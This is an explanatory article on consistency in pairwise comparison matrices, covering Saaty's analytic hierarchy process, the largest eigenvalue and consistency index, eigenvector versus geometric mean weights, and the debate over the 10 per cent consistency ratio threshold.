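# Consistency and cycles in pairwise comparison data: Saaty's consistency ratio, the largest eigenvalue and the ranking that results

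## What are pairwise comparisons, and when do they fit together?

Pairwise comparison is a way of ranking several items, or measuring how much they differ, by judging them two at a time. Someone who can't rank six job offers can usually say which of two is better, and perhaps how much better. Psychologists measure tastes and attitudes this way, decision analysts use it to decide how much weight to give cost relative to safety, and sports leagues produce the same kind of data when every team plays every other. Because each judgment is made separately, the judgments may be inconsistent. A person may prefer apples to oranges, oranges to bananas, and bananas to apples. More often the order is consistent but the strengths of preference are not. For example, a person may judge apples twice as good as oranges and oranges three times as good as bananas, which implies that apples are six times as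 good as bananas, but then judge them only twice as good.

People made pairwise comparisons before there was a mathematical theory of them. In an early experiment, Barrett, in *The Order of Merit Method and the Method of Paired Comparisons*, had people compare weights by heaviness, handwriting by excellence and propositions by how firmly they believed them. Thurstone (1927), in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, gave a statistical theory. One observer gives different answers about the same pair on different occasions, and Thurstone used the share of occasions on which one item wins to place the two items on a scale. In 1940 the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith counted the circles in a judge's answers. *Axiomatizations of inconsistency indices for triads* (2018) calls theirs "probably" the first concept of inconsistency, and *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison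 data* (2026) describes their test as still a standard tool. All this work needed only the direction of each preference, but the mathematician Thomas Saaty also asked how strong it was. Saaty (1977) presented the theory in *A Scaling Method for Priorities in Hierarchical Structures*, and his 1980 book turned it into a general method for making decisions, the analytic hierarchy process (AHP).

### The scale and the matrix

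In Saaty's method, a judge says which of two items has more of a given property, and how much more. The judge may answer in words, which the analyst then turns into a number on the Saaty scale.

| Number | Saaty's label in 1977 |
|---|---|
| 1 | Equal importance |
| 3 | Weak importance of one over another |
| 5 | Essential or strong importance |
| 7 | Demonstrated importance |
| 9 | Absolute importance |
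| 2, 4, 6, 8 | Compromises between the neighbouring grades |

The words attached to the numbers have since changed. Saaty's *On the Measurement of Intangibles* (2013) uses "moderately" for a 3, while Obata and Shiraishi's *Size Independence of Consistency Index for Pairwise Comparison Matrices* (2026) uses it for a 7, so a reader comparing two studies should rely on the numbers.

Saaty gave two reasons for ending the scale at 9. The first was the psychologist George Miller's finding that people cannot compare more than about seven objects at once, give or take two, without confusion. This argument is loose because it applies a limit on the number of objects to the number of grades. The second was that he tried 25 rival scales in five applications, including problems with known answers such as the distances of cities from Philadelphia, and the scale from 1 to 9 came closest overall.

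The numbers go into a pairwise comparison matrix, a square table A with one row and one column for each item. The entry a_ij, in row i and column j, is the judge's estimate of how many times as good item i is as item j. The judge compares each pair once, and the opposite entry is the reciprocal, a_ji = 1/a_ij. If i is 4 times as good as j, then j is a quarter as good as i. The diagonal entries are 1 because each item is equal to itself. A matrix of n items therefore takes n(n − 1)/2 judgements, which is 3 for three items, 28 for eight and 190 for twenty.

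*Hierarchies and Priorities*, the opening chapter of Saaty's 1980 book, gives a small example with real judgements. Four chairs, A to D, stand in a line leading away from a light. An observer beside the light judges how much brighter each chair looks than each of the others. A scores 5 against B, 6 against C and 7 against D. B scores 4 against C and 6 against D, and C scores 4 against D. These six judgements go above the diagonal of the matrix and their reciprocals go below it. The row for B, for example, is 1/5, 1, 4, 6.

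In the AHP, the analyst breaks a decision into a goal, criteria and options. One matrix compares the criteria with each other, and for each criterion a further matrix compares the options. Saaty illustrates this with an imaginary family choosing among three houses on eight criteria. The family makes 28 judgements about the criteria and then 3 about the houses under each criterion, 52 in all. Each matrix yields a set of weights, positive numbers that express how much each item counts. To score a house, the analyst multiplies its weight on each criterion by that criterion's weight and adds the results. House B scores 0.369, house A 0.345 and house C 0.285. This fairly narrow win depends on nine matrices, any of which may contain judgements that do not fit together.

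### Consistent, transitive and circular judgements

A matrix is consistent when a_ij × a_jk = a_ik for every three items i, j and k. If someone prefers spring to summer by a factor of 2 and summer to winter by a factor of 3, consistency requires that they prefer spring to winter by a factor of 6.

This condition holds exactly when there are weights w_i such that a_ij = w_i/w_j for every pair. If such weights exist, then a_ij × a_jk = (w_i/w_j) × (w_j/w_k) = w_i/w_k = a_ik, so the matrix is consistent. Conversely, if the matrix is consistent, its first column gives the weights, w_i = a_i1. Consistency means that a_ij = a_i1 × a_1j, and since a_1j is the reciprocal of a_j1, this equals a_i1/a_j1 = w_i/w_j. The weights are unique apart from their overall size, and analysts usually scale them to add up to 1.

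In a consistent matrix, n − 1 judgements fix all the others, provided they link every item to the rest, so the remaining judgements are redundant. They are still worth collecting because people make errors, and a second route to the same ratio adds information. However, the routes nearly always disagree. Four items and the 17 values of the Saaty scale allow 24,137,569 different matrices, and Obata and Shiraishi report that only 343 of them, about one in 70,000, are consistent.

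In the chair example, the observer judged A to be 5 times as bright as B and B 4 times as bright as C. To be consistent, the observer would have had to judge A 20 times as bright as C, a number the scale does not contain, but the observer said 6. The true ratios can be calculated because illumination falls with the square of the distance, and Saaty gives the distances as 9, 15, 21 and 28 yards. The ratios are about 2.8 for A to B, 2.0 for B to C and 5.4 for A to C. The direct judgement of 6 was therefore good and the other two were too large, which nobody could have worked out from the inconsistency alone.

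Judgements are transitive when anyone who prefers i to j and j to k also prefers i to k, so the preferences never form a cycle. Every consistent matrix is transitive, because if a_ij and a_jk both exceed 1, so does their product a_ik. Transitivity is a much weaker condition than consistency because it ignores how strong the preferences are. The observer's judgements of the chairs, for example, are transitive and give the right order, but they are not consistent.

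When transitivity fails among three items, they form a circular triad, in which the judge prefers the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. Without ties, three comparisons have eight possible outcomes, of which six give an order and two give a circle. Ties allow other intransitive cases, such as a first item that ties with both a second and a third while the third beats the second. *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (2017) extends the count to these cases. Obata and Shiraishi attribute circles to slips of attention, ambiguity or noise in the judgement, but these cannot explain every circle. Saaty's own example has no judge to correct, because the circle comes from game results in which one team loses to a second, the second loses to a third, and the first beats the third.

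For any three items a single number, the triad ratio, measures how badly the judgements miss:

d = a_ij × a_jk / a_ik

The numerator is the preference for i over k inferred through j, and the denominator is the preference the judge stated directly. The ratio equals 1 when the two agree. Three examples, each with items 1, 2 and 3, show the possible cases.

| Case | 1 over 2 | 2 over 3 | 1 over 3 | Triad ratio d |
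|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 2 | 3 | 6 | 2 × 3 / 6 = 1 |
| Transitive but inconsistent | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 × 3 / 3 = 3 |
| Circular | 3 | 3 | 1/3 | 3 × 3 / (1/3) = 27 |

In the second case, all three judgements support the order 1, 2, 3, but the direct preference for 1 over 3 is a third of what the other two imply. The third case reverses one judgement without changing its strength, and the ratio rises from 3 to 27.

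Taking the items in reverse order turns d into 1/d, so a ratio of 1/3 is as inconsistent as a ratio of 3. *On Axiomatization of Inconsistency Indicators for Pairwise Comparisons* (2013) therefore measures a triad's distance from consistency by the absolute value of ln d, which is the same for both. This distance is 0, 1.10 and 3.30 for the three cases. A triad can have a large ratio without forming a circle. Judgements of 5, 5 and 2 are transitive and give d = 12.5, while a circle in which every preference has strength 2 gives d = 8.

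A matrix comparing n items contains n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triads, and it is consistent exactly when every triad has a ratio of 1. The chairs form four triads, with ratios between 2.7 and 4.3.

### Two ways of deriving weights

Any column of a consistent matrix gives the weights. The judgements 2, 3 and 6 give 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the ratios of these weights reproduce every judgement exactly. No weights can do that for an inconsistent matrix, so the analyst needs a rule for choosing weights that fit the judgements approximately. There are many such rules, and Bozóki and Csató (2026), in *Theoretical properties of the eigenvector method*, name two as the most widely used.

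The geometric mean method is simpler. It multiplies the n entries in each item's row, takes the nth root of the product, and divides each root by the sum of the roots so that the weights add up to 1. For the judgements 3, 3 and 3, the rows are (1, 3, 3), (1/3, 1, 3) and (1/3, 1/3, 1). Their products are 9, 1 and 1/9, the cube roots are 2.08, 1 and 0.48, and the weights are 0.584, 0.281 and 0.135.

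The eigenvector method is Saaty's, and the reasoning behind it goes as follows. Each comparison of item i with some item j yields an estimate of i's weight, namely a_ij × w_j. If j weighs 0.2 and i is three times as good, i should weigh 0.6. In a consistent matrix all n estimates for an item are equal, and they add up to n times its weight. In an inconsistent matrix they scatter. Saaty's method looks for weights such that the sum of the estimates is still the same multiple of the weight for every item. In symbols,

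Aw = λmax w

where w is the column of weights and λmax is the common multiple. A column of numbers that keeps its proportions when the matrix multiplies it is an eigenvector of the matrix, and the factor by which it grows is the eigenvalue. A matrix can have several of each, but a theorem of Oskar Perron guarantees that a table of positive numbers has only one eigenvector with all entries positive, apart from its overall size, and that this one belongs to the largest eigenvalue. To find it, a computer can start from equal weights, multiply them by the matrix, rescale them to add up to 1, and repeat until they stop changing. The multiple λmax equals n for a consistent matrix and exceeds n for any other, and Saaty built his consistency index on that excess.

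Multiplying the weights 0.584, 0.281 and 0.135 by their matrix gives 1.832, 0.881 and 0.423. Each is about 3.14 times the original weight, so the geometric mean weights are also the eigenvector. As Bozóki and Csató note, the two methods agree for every matrix of three items and for every consistent matrix. With three items, the geometric mean spreads the misfit evenly. In the example, the first two judgements of 3 exceed their fitted ratio, 2.08, by a factor of 1.44, and the third falls short of its fitted ratio, 4.33, by the same factor. Every row then has one estimate too high by that factor, one too low by it and one exact, so the multiple is the same for all three rows. For the circular triad in the table, the product of each row is 1, and both methods give three equal weights.

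With four or more items, the methods can give different weights, though the differences are often small. For the chairs, *Hierarchies and Priorities* gives 0.61, 0.24, 0.10 and 0.04 by the geometric mean and 0.61, 0.24, 0.10 and 0.05 by the eigenvector. The inverse square law gives 0.61, 0.22, 0.11 and 0.06, so both methods recover the true brightness rather well from judgements that were individually somewhat inaccurate. The eigenvector remains more popular, although Bozóki and Csató point out that the geometric mean has strong axiomatic support.

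## Why does the largest eigenvalue measure inconsistency?

λmax is defined as the factor by which the matrix enlarges the eigenvector weights, and this definition doesn't involve consistency. We can see the connection by comparing each judgement with the ratio of weights it estimates. Saaty proved the result in 1977, and *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), a paper on grading the output of language models, gives the same proof line by line.

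### The error factors

Let w be the eigenvector weights of a matrix of n items. The error factor of a judgement is the judgement divided by the ratio of the two weights:

e_ij = a_ij × w_j / w_i

A factor of 1 means the weights reproduce the judgement exactly, and a factor of 2 means the judgement is twice as large as the weights imply. Every factor on the diagonal is 1. Opposite entries have reciprocal factors, e_ji = 1/e_ij, because the judgements are reciprocal.

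Row i of the equation Aw = λmax w says that a_i1 w_1 + a_i2 w_2 + … + a_in w_n = λmax w_i. Dividing both sides by w_i gives

e_i1 + e_i2 + … + e_in = λmax

so the error factors in every row add up to λmax. Now add the n rows together. The diagonal contributes n ones, and each pair of items contributes a factor and its reciprocal:

nλmax = n + Σ_{i<j} (e_ij + 1/e_ij)

There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Taking 2 away for each pair removes n(n − 1) from both sides, which leaves nλmax − n² on the left once the remaining n has moved across. Dividing by n gives the result:

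λmax − n = (1/n) Σ_{i<j} (e_ij + 1/e_ij − 2)

Each term in the sum equals (√e_ij − 1/√e_ij)². A square is never negative, so λmax is never less than n. It equals n only if every error factor is 1, which means a_ij = w_i/w_j for every pair and the matrix is consistent. Conversely, the weights of a consistent matrix reproduce every judgement, so all the factors are 1 and λmax = n.

In the formula, a judgement that is double what it should be adds 0.5 to the sum, the same as one that is half what it should be. An error of 10 per cent adds only 0.009, while an error by a factor of 3 adds 1.33.

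For the four chairs of the brightness experiment, the calculation runs as follows.

| Pair | Judgement | Ratio of the weights | Error factor e | e + 1/e − 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 5 | 2.63 | 1.90 | 0.428 |
| A to C | 6 | 6.13 | 0.98 | 0.000 |
| A to D | 7 | 13.73 | 0.51 | 0.471 |
| B to C | 4 | 2.33 | 1.72 | 0.299 |
| B to D | 6 | 5.22 | 1.15 | 0.019 |
| C to D | 4 | 2.24 | 1.79 | 0.346 |

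The last column adds up to 1.563. A quarter of that is 0.39, so λmax is 4.39, the value Saaty reported.

An error factor uses the weights to compare a judgement with the other judgements, not with the true ratio. By the inverse square law, chair B is 3.5 times as bright as chair D. The observer judged it to be 6 times as bright, which is too high by a factor of 1.72. The error factor is only 1.15 because the observer also overestimated B against C and C against D. Saaty warned in 1977 that a more consistent matrix need not be closer to reality.

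### From the eigenvalue to the consistency index

Saaty's consistency index divides the excess of λmax over n by n − 1:

CI = (λmax − n)/(n − 1)

For the chairs, CI is 0.39/3 = 0.13. Saaty (1991), in *Some Mathematical Concepts of the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, explains the divisor, n − 1, using the other eigenvalues. The eigenvalues of any matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, which here is n. In a consistent matrix, λmax equals n and the other n − 1 eigenvalues are zero. When inconsistency pushes λmax above n, the others must add up to n − λmax, and CI is their average with the sign reversed.

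In Saaty's 1977 matrix of the distances of six cities from Philadelphia, for example, the largest eigenvalue is 6.45. The other five are −0.260 and two complex conjugate pairs with real parts −0.230 and 0.133. The imaginary parts cancel within each pair, so the five add up to about −0.45, and CI is 0.09.

The divisor has a second effect that is easier to interpret. Dividing the formula for λmax − n by n − 1 puts n(n − 1) under the sum, which is twice the number of pairs. So CI is the average, over all pairs of items, of

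½(e_ij + 1/e_ij) − 1

Dijkstra (2011) writes the index in this form in *On the extraction of weights from pairwise comparison matrices*. For small errors, the expression is very nearly half the square of ln e_ij, so CI is about half the mean squared error, with errors measured on a logarithmic scale. On this scale, a comparison twice as large as it should be counts the same as one half as large as it should be.

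A CI can therefore be converted into an error factor. If every judgement missed its fitted ratio by the same factor, a CI of 0.10 would correspond to a factor of 1.56, and the chairs' CI of 0.13 to a factor of 1.66. The observer's errors were typically a factor of 1.76 when measured against the inverse square law instead of the fitted weights.

Saaty put the same idea more strongly, stating that twice the CI is the variance of the judge's errors. This is true of errors measured from the fitted weights, but those are smaller on average than the errors the judge made, because the method chooses the weights to fit the judgements. Crawford and Williams (1985) allow for this in *The Analysis of Subjective Judgment Matrices*, a RAND Corporation report. Their measure divides the sum of the squared logarithmic errors by (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 instead of the number of judgements, because fitting the weights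 in effect uses up n − 1 of the judgements. By the same reasoning, a judge whose logarithmic errors have variance σ² should produce a CI of roughly σ²(n − 2)/(2n), not σ²/2.

Their simulations support this. With a variance of 0.25, Saaty's reading predicts a CI of 0.125 for any number of items. The simulated matrices had an average CI of 0.080 with five items (the corrected formula gives 0.075), 0.095 with seven (0.089) and 0.108 with ten (0.100). A judge whose accuracy stays the same therefore looks somewhat less consistent as the list of items grows. Saaty's consistency ratio is meant to adjust for size by dividing CI by the random index, the average CI of matrices filled at random.

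Because CI is an average, it can also stay low when one judgement is bad and the rest are good. Suppose someone judges six items all equal, except for one pair judged 6 to 1. *On Axiomatization of Inconsistency Indicators for Pairwise Comparisons* calculates a λmax of 6.406 for this case, which gives a CI of 0.081. With only three items, the same error gives a CI of 0.184. The paper shows that, however large a single error is, CI falls below any chosen limit if the matrix has enough items.

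### The formula for three items

With three items, λmax depends only on the triad ratio d = a_12 × a_23 / a_13. The error factors combined in the same way, e_12 × e_23 / e_13, also equal d, because the weights cancel. If d is not 1, changing the weights can therefore move the error from one judgement to another but cannot remove it.

The eigenvector weights of three items spread it evenly, so e_12 and e_23 both equal some number t and e_13 equals 1/t. Then t³ = d, and t is the cube root of d. Every row of error factors consists of 1, t and 1/t, and since each row adds up to λmax,

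λmax = 1 + d^(1/3) + d^(−1/3)

For the judgements 3, 3 and 3, d is 3 and its cube root is 1.442. This gives λmax = 1 + 1.442 + 0.693 = 3.136, and CI = 0.136/2 = 0.068. For a small misfit, CI is approximately (ln d)²/18, which here comes to 0.067.

The formula gives the same value for d and 1/d, as it should. With four or more items there are several triads, so λmax no longer depends on a single ratio and usually has to be found numerically as a root of the matrix's characteristic polynomial.

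### Saaty's case for the eigenvector

The index is based on the eigenvector weights, which Saaty held to be the only proper weights for a nearly consistent matrix. In his 1977 argument, he assumed that a judge has true weights in mind and reports their ratios with small errors. The reported matrix is then a slightly altered version of a consistent one, whose eigenvector gives the true weights. Small changes to a matrix change its eigenvector only slightly, so the eigenvector of the reported judgements must lie close to the true weights.

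In *Decision-Making with the AHP*, Saaty presents a later argument as a proof of necessity. The AHP scores an option as a weighted sum over the criteria, and Saaty applies the same operation to a single matrix. He starts with candidate weights x, multiplies each judgement in a row by the weight of the item in that column, and adds along the row. The result, Ax, is a new set of weights. If its proportions differ from those of x, the operation can be repeated indefinitely, with no reason to stop at any particular set. Saaty concludes that the operation must leave the proportions of proper weights unchanged, so that Ax = cx for some positive number c. By Perron's theorem, only the eigenvector satisfies this condition.

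Saaty also rejected the usual alternative, which is to choose the weights whose ratios lie closest to the judgements, because he thought it neglects indirect evidence. If i is twice as good as k and k is three times as good as j, those two judgements are evidence about i and j even though neither compares them directly. Multiplying the matrix by itself adds up all such two-step chains, and higher powers add up longer ones. As the chains lengthen, the row sums of these powers, scaled to add up to 1, approach the eigenvector. In 1991 he advised using only the eigenvector for important decisions, because even a close approximation can reverse the order of two items.

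He limited the claim to nearly consistent matrices. When inconsistency is large, he advised revising the judgements first, or putting off the decision until better information is available.

### The case for the geometric mean

Crawford and Williams answered the argument from small disturbances by pointing out that many other rules also give the right weights for a consistent matrix and change only slightly when the judgements change slightly. Examples are adding up each row, taking any single column, and taking the geometric mean of each row. Continuity therefore rules out some bad methods but is no reason to prefer the eigenvector to the remaining ones.

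The argument from self-reproducing weights is harder to dismiss, but it depends on adding the estimates. Dijkstra instead multiplies the n estimates a_ij × w_j for each item i and takes the nth root. If the weights are scaled so that their product is 1, only the geometric means of the rows reproduce themselves. In the argument from chains, averaging by multiplication likewise gives the geometric means at every chain length, so the length doesn't have to grow without limit.

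Saaty's proof therefore shows that the eigenvector is necessary only if we already accept that the estimates should be added. He adds them because the AHP adds across criteria, but the analogy is weak. Criteria contribute separate parts of a total score, whereas the numbers a_ij × w_j are repeated estimates of one weight. Multiplication has a clear advantage for repeated estimates of a ratio, because it treats the items equally. If one estimate is that i is twice as good as j and another is that i is half as good as j, the geometric mean of 2 and 1/2 is 1. The ordinary average is 1.25, which favours whichever item is named first.

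The geometric mean also has a justification that owes nothing to this analogy. Crawford and Williams look for the weights that minimise

S = Σ_{i<j} (ln a_ij − ln w_i + ln w_j)²

which is the sum of the squared logarithms of the error factors. Scale the weights so that their logarithms add up to zero. Setting the derivative of S with respect to ln w_i to zero then gives ln w_i as the average of the logarithms in row i, so w_i is the geometric mean of the row. This is ordinary least squares, applied to logarithms because the data are ratios. If the judge's errors are independent and their logarithms follow a normal distribution with equal variance, the same weights are also the maximum likelihood estimate, the one under which the observed judgements are most probable. Dijkstra shows that a weaker assumption, that errors in either direction are equally likely in a certain joint sense, is enough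 to motivate the method.

CI is roughly half the mean squared logarithmic error, so the geometric mean minimises almost the same quantity that Saaty's index measures. The eigenvector does not in general minimise even the exact expression for CI. Dijkstra evaluated that expression with the eigenvector weights and the geometric mean weights for 40,000 random matrices. The geometric mean gave the lower value in 70 per cent of cases with seven items and 57 per cent with ten.

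Defenders of the eigenvector have replied that it too minimises a distance, which the mathematician J. Fichtner constructed in 1984. This distance compares two matrices by their eigenvectors and adds a term containing their largest eigenvalues. Dijkstra points out that replacing the eigenvectors with the weights from another method would justify that method equally well. Crawford and Williams object that no sequence of different matrices approaches a limit under Fichtner's distance, so the distance does not express closeness in any useful sense.

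The choice between the geometric mean and the eigenvector matters more when the errors are large. Crawford and Williams started from known weights, disturbed their ratios at random and measured how well each method recovered the weights. In one set of trials, the logarithms of the errors were normally distributed, which favours the geometric mean in theory. Another set used a quite different distribution. In that second set, with ten items and an average CI of 0.066, the total squared error over 1,000 trials was 1.73 for the geometric mean and 1.75 for the eigenvector. When the average CI was 0.519, the totals were 10.7 and 14.4, and the geometric mean came closer to the known weights in 74 per cent of the trials. *A Statistical Look at Saaty's Method of Estimating Pairwise Preferences* (Genest and Rivest, 1994) gave theoretical support to the finding that the two methods tend to produce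 similar estimates.

The case for the geometric mean is therefore stronger, though the practical gain is usually small for nearly consistent matrices, the only ones Saaty's claim covered. The objections to his weights do not apply to his index, CI. The proof that λmax is at least n holds whichever weights the analyst uses, and Genest and Rivest gave CI a statistical interpretation and an approximate distribution. An analyst can therefore rank the items by geometric means and still report CI as a measure of how inconsistent the judgements are.

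## Where does the 10 per cent rule come from, and does it hold for every size?

The four chairs' CI of 0.13 is hard to interpret on its own. Saaty compared a matrix's CI with the random index (RI), the average CI of matrices of the same size filled at random. His consistency ratio (CR) is CI divided by RI, so a CR of 0 means perfect consistency, and a CR of 1 means the judgements are as inconsistent as random ones are on average. By Saaty's rule, a matrix is acceptable if its CR is 0.10 or less.

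### Working out the ratio

*Inconsistency thresholds for incomplete pairwise comparison matrices* (Ágoston and Csató, 2021) describes how to simulate RI. For each entry above the diagonal, a computer draws one of the 17 values of the Saaty scale, all equally likely. It then calculates CI, repeats this for many matrices and averages the results. The table compares the RI values that Obata and Shiraishi reproduce from Saaty's books with the later ones that Ágoston and Csató use. The last two columns give the limits that follow from Saaty's values.

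| Items | Saaty's RI | Later RI | Highest CI allowed | Highest λmax allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.524 | 0.058 | 3.116 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.884 | 0.090 | 4.270 |
| 5 | 1.12 | 1.109 | 0.112 | 5.448 |
| 6 | 1.24 | 1.249 | 0.124 | 6.620 |
| 7 | 1.32 | 1.341 | 0.132 | 7.792 |
| 8 | 1.41 | 1.404 | 0.141 | 8.987 |
| 9 | 1.45 | 1.451 | 0.145 | 10.160 |
| 10 | 1.49 | 1.486 | 0.149 | 11.341 |

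Published tables differ because researchers simulated different numbers of matrices in different ways. Simulation is unnecessary for three items, since there are only 17³ = 4,913 possible matrices. The formula for three items gives these matrices an average CI of 0.524, so Saaty's 0.58 is about a tenth too high. For other sizes, the choice of table changes the verdict only when a matrix is close to the 10 per cent limit. For example, a six-item matrix with a λmax of 6.622 fails by Saaty's table but passes by the later one.

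Obata and Shiraishi give a five-item matrix that can serve as an example.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| **2** | 1/3 | 1 | 1/7 | 1/5 | 1/7 |
| **3** | 3 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| **4** | 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| **5** | 5 | 7 | 1/5 | 3 | 1 |

The eigenvector weights are about 0.077, 0.034, 0.425, 0.193 and 0.271, and λmax is 5.750. CI is therefore 0.750/4 = 0.1875, and CR is 0.1875/1.12 = 0.167, so the judgements fail the 10 per cent rule. Most of the inconsistency comes from items 3, 4 and 5. The judge rates item 3 five times as good as item 5 and item 5 three times as good as item 4, yet calls items 3 and 4 equal.

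The chair comparisons also fail the 10 per cent rule, with a CR of 0.13/0.90 = 0.14, although the observer put the chairs in the right order. Saaty's matrix of distances from Philadelphia passes, with a CR of 0.07.

### Why 0.10?

Saaty first set the limit at a CI of 0.1, which Obata and Shiraishi say had no theoretical basis. When he introduced RI to allow for size, he kept the limit of 0.1 but applied it to CR. This made the rule stricter for three and four items, where RI is below 1, and looser for five or more.

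Saaty's reasons concern proportion rather than probability. Comparion's *Inconsistency Ratio*, a help page for decision software, reports his rule of thumb that people need some inconsistency to learn new things but should be about ten times more consistent than inconsistent. Decision Lens' *What is the impact of inconsistency* gives a longer version, in which changing a number by one per cent or less makes no real difference and a very large change replaces the number with a different one. A change of about a tenth is big enough to notice but leaves the original recognisable.

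These are good reasons to tolerate some inconsistency. In 2001 Saaty added that once a matrix is nearly consistent, it is hard to tell which judgements to change, so making it fully consistent would be arbitrary and could distort the weights. But an order of magnitude is only a rough size, so none of these reasons justifies choosing 0.10 over 0.05 or 0.20. They also don't explain why inconsistency should be measured against that of a random matrix.

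Small matrices have a stricter limit. Claudio Garuti, a defender of the AHP, puts it at 0.05 for three items in *Reflections on Common Misunderstanding When Using AHP* (2018). Bose (2025), in *Classifying Inconsistency in AHP Pairwise Comparison Matrices Using Machine Learning*, gives 0.05 for both three and four. For three items, a CR limit of 0.10 allows the triad ratio d to reach 2.76, while a limit of 0.05 allows only 2.06. Judgements of 3, 3 and 3 have a CR of 0.12 and fail both limits.

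### Too strict or too lax?

Bose objects to the use of random matrices because real judges have preferences, so the average inconsistency of random answers is a poor guide to how consistent judges should be. Bose therefore simulated judges who make errors. The computer drew weights at random, calculated the true ratios, and replaced each ratio above 1 with one of the five nearest whole numbers on the scale, chosen at random. Of the 20,000 matrices simulated at each size, 28 per cent passed Saaty's test with four items, 7 per cent with seven and 0.3 per cent with twelve. Bose concludes that the rule is too strict, especially for long lists.

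However, these simulated judges are rather bad. If one item is 1.02 times as good as another, the five nearest whole numbers are 1 to 5, so the judge may well call it five times as good. The falling pass rate can also be explained without a harsher standard. Crawford and Williams's simulated judges were equally accurate at every size, and dividing their average CI by RI gives 0.071 with five items and 0.072 with both seven and ten. Dividing by RI therefore removes almost all of the effect of size for judges of this kind.

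Chance still affects whether a judge passes. CI averages over 66 pairs in a list of twelve but 6 in a list of four, so it varies less for the longer list. As lists grow, judges whose CR is typically 0.07 become more likely to pass, and those whose CR is typically 0.13 become more likely to fail. Bose's judges probably belong to the second group.

Garuti defends the index, but his figures come close to supporting the opposite complaint, that the rule is too lenient. Critics had imagined someone comparing three bars of equal length who calls the first twice as long as the third. This is an error of 100 per cent, yet the CR is only about 0.05. Garuti replies that CR assesses the whole set of judgements, not any single one, and that an error should be judged by its effect on the weights. Here the weights become 0.413, 0.327 and 0.260 instead of a third each. On Garuti's own measure of similarity,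 this is an 85.7 per cent match, just above the 85 per cent he accepts.

The same defence fails for long lists, where the other judgements dilute a single bad one. Garuti finds that a matrix of 15 equal items still passes at 0.10 when one entry is 50 instead of 1, although the similarity of the weights drops to 79.7 per cent. He replies that nobody should compare more than nine items at once or use numbers as large as 50. But he concedes that 10 per cent may be too lax in some cases, and suggests 6 or 7 per cent for matrices of more than three items.

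### How often random judgements pass

As a test of whether a judge is doing better than chance, the rule is much stricter at some sizes than at others. Of the 4,913 possible three-item matrices, 1,087 have a CR of 0.10 or less, so a judge answering at random passes 22 per cent of the time.

For larger matrices, *Refined thresholds for inconsistency* (Ágoston and Csató, 2026) reports the share of random matrices that pass the 10 per cent rule when some comparisons are missing, using an RI adjusted for the gaps. With two comparisons missing, about 15 per cent pass with four items, 1.2 per cent with five and 0.05 per cent with six. With five or six items, each comparison added roughly halves the share. If that trend continues, about one complete random matrix in 400 would pass with five items and one in 10,000 with six.

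As the number of items grows, the average CI of random matrices rises and the spread narrows. In Ágoston and Csató's 2021 simulations with one comparison missing, a tenth of the average CI was 1 standard deviation below the average for four items and 3.4 below it for seven. Passing the 10 per cent rule is therefore weak evidence against random answering with three items, but very strong evidence with seven.

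One could instead fix the share of random matrices that pass. Bose credits Dodd, Donegan and McMaster (1993) with proposing statistical acceptance levels. The simplest version would accept only matrices more consistent than 95 per cent of random ones. With three items, this would reject judgements of 2, 2 and 3, whose CR is below 0.01, because more than 5 per cent of random matrices are at least as consistent. With six items, it would accept much more inconsistency than Saaty's rule does. Few analysts would want these limits, because most already assume that their judges aren't answering at random.

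Alonso and Lamata (2006) left the strictness to the user. They fitted a straight line to the average λmax of random matrices and accept a matrix if

λmax ≤ n + α(1.7699n − 4.3513)

where the user chooses α. The expression in brackets is close to (n − 1) × RI, so setting α at 0.1 gives nearly the same limits as Saaty's rule. This has the merit of letting an important decision have a stricter limit than a trivial one, but the user still has to find a reason for the number.

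### Leaving out one item

Obata and Shiraishi approach the problem of size without assuming anything about how judges make errors. If a judge has compared five items, deleting one item's row and column leaves the matrix that the same answers would have produced for the other four. The judge is no more or less consistent, so Obata and Shiraishi require the average index of the smaller matrices to equal the index of the whole. Individual smaller matrices may have a different index, because one of them may omit an item involved in a bad judgement.

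Their five-item matrix shows what this involves.

| Item left out | CI | CR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.247 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.282 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.039 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.172 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.011 | 0.01 |
| Average | 0.150 | 0.167 |
| None (all five items) | 0.188 | 0.167 |

The average CR matches that of the full matrix, while the average CI is a fifth too low. The fault is probably in the comparison between items 3 and 5, because the judgements pass comfortably in the rows that omit either item.

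Such a close match is partly luck. Obata and Shiraishi tested the indices more generally on 3,000 random matrices at each size from 4 to 7. CI was far from meeting the requirement at four items but came closer as the matrices grew. CR nearly met it from five items up, but not at four. Some of CR's discrepancy at four items may come from Saaty's RI for three items, which makes every three-item CR about a tenth too low. An index by Peláez and Lamata, which averages over triads, meets the requirement exactly at every size.

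Together with the figures from Crawford and Williams, this is fairly good evidence that a given CR means much the same for five items as for seven. It is weaker evidence about matrices near the 0.10 limit, because random matrices have CRs averaging about 1, ten times that limit. Even if the CR is comparable across sizes, 0.10 may not be the right limit.

### When comparisons are missing

Judges often leave some pairs out because a long list takes too much time, a comparison seems improper, or they don't know enough about one of the items. The usual way to calculate CI is then to fill the gaps with the values that make λmax as small as possible. Only one set of values does this, provided the known comparisons link all the items, directly or through others.

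Such a matrix looks more consistent than it would if the judge had answered everything, because the missing answers are filled in with the values most favourable to consistency. Dividing by the ordinary RI is therefore too lenient, as Csató and Bozóki (2026) explain in *Incomplete pairwise comparison matrices and their applications*. At the extreme, a judge who makes only the n − 1 comparisons needed to link n items can't contradict themselves.

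In 2021 Ágoston and Csató calculated a new RI for each number of gaps. They generated a million random matrices for each case and filled the gaps with the best values between 1/9 and 9. With four items, RI falls from 0.884 to 0.583 with one comparison missing and 0.306 with two. With six items and five missing, it is 0.634, about half its full value. A simple formula comes close to these results:

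RI with m missing ≈ RI × [1 − 2m/((n − 1)(n − 2))]

A full set of comparisons contains (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 redundant ones, and the formula reduces RI in proportion to the number missing. For ten items with seven missing comparisons, it gives 1.197, compared with a simulated value of 1.215.

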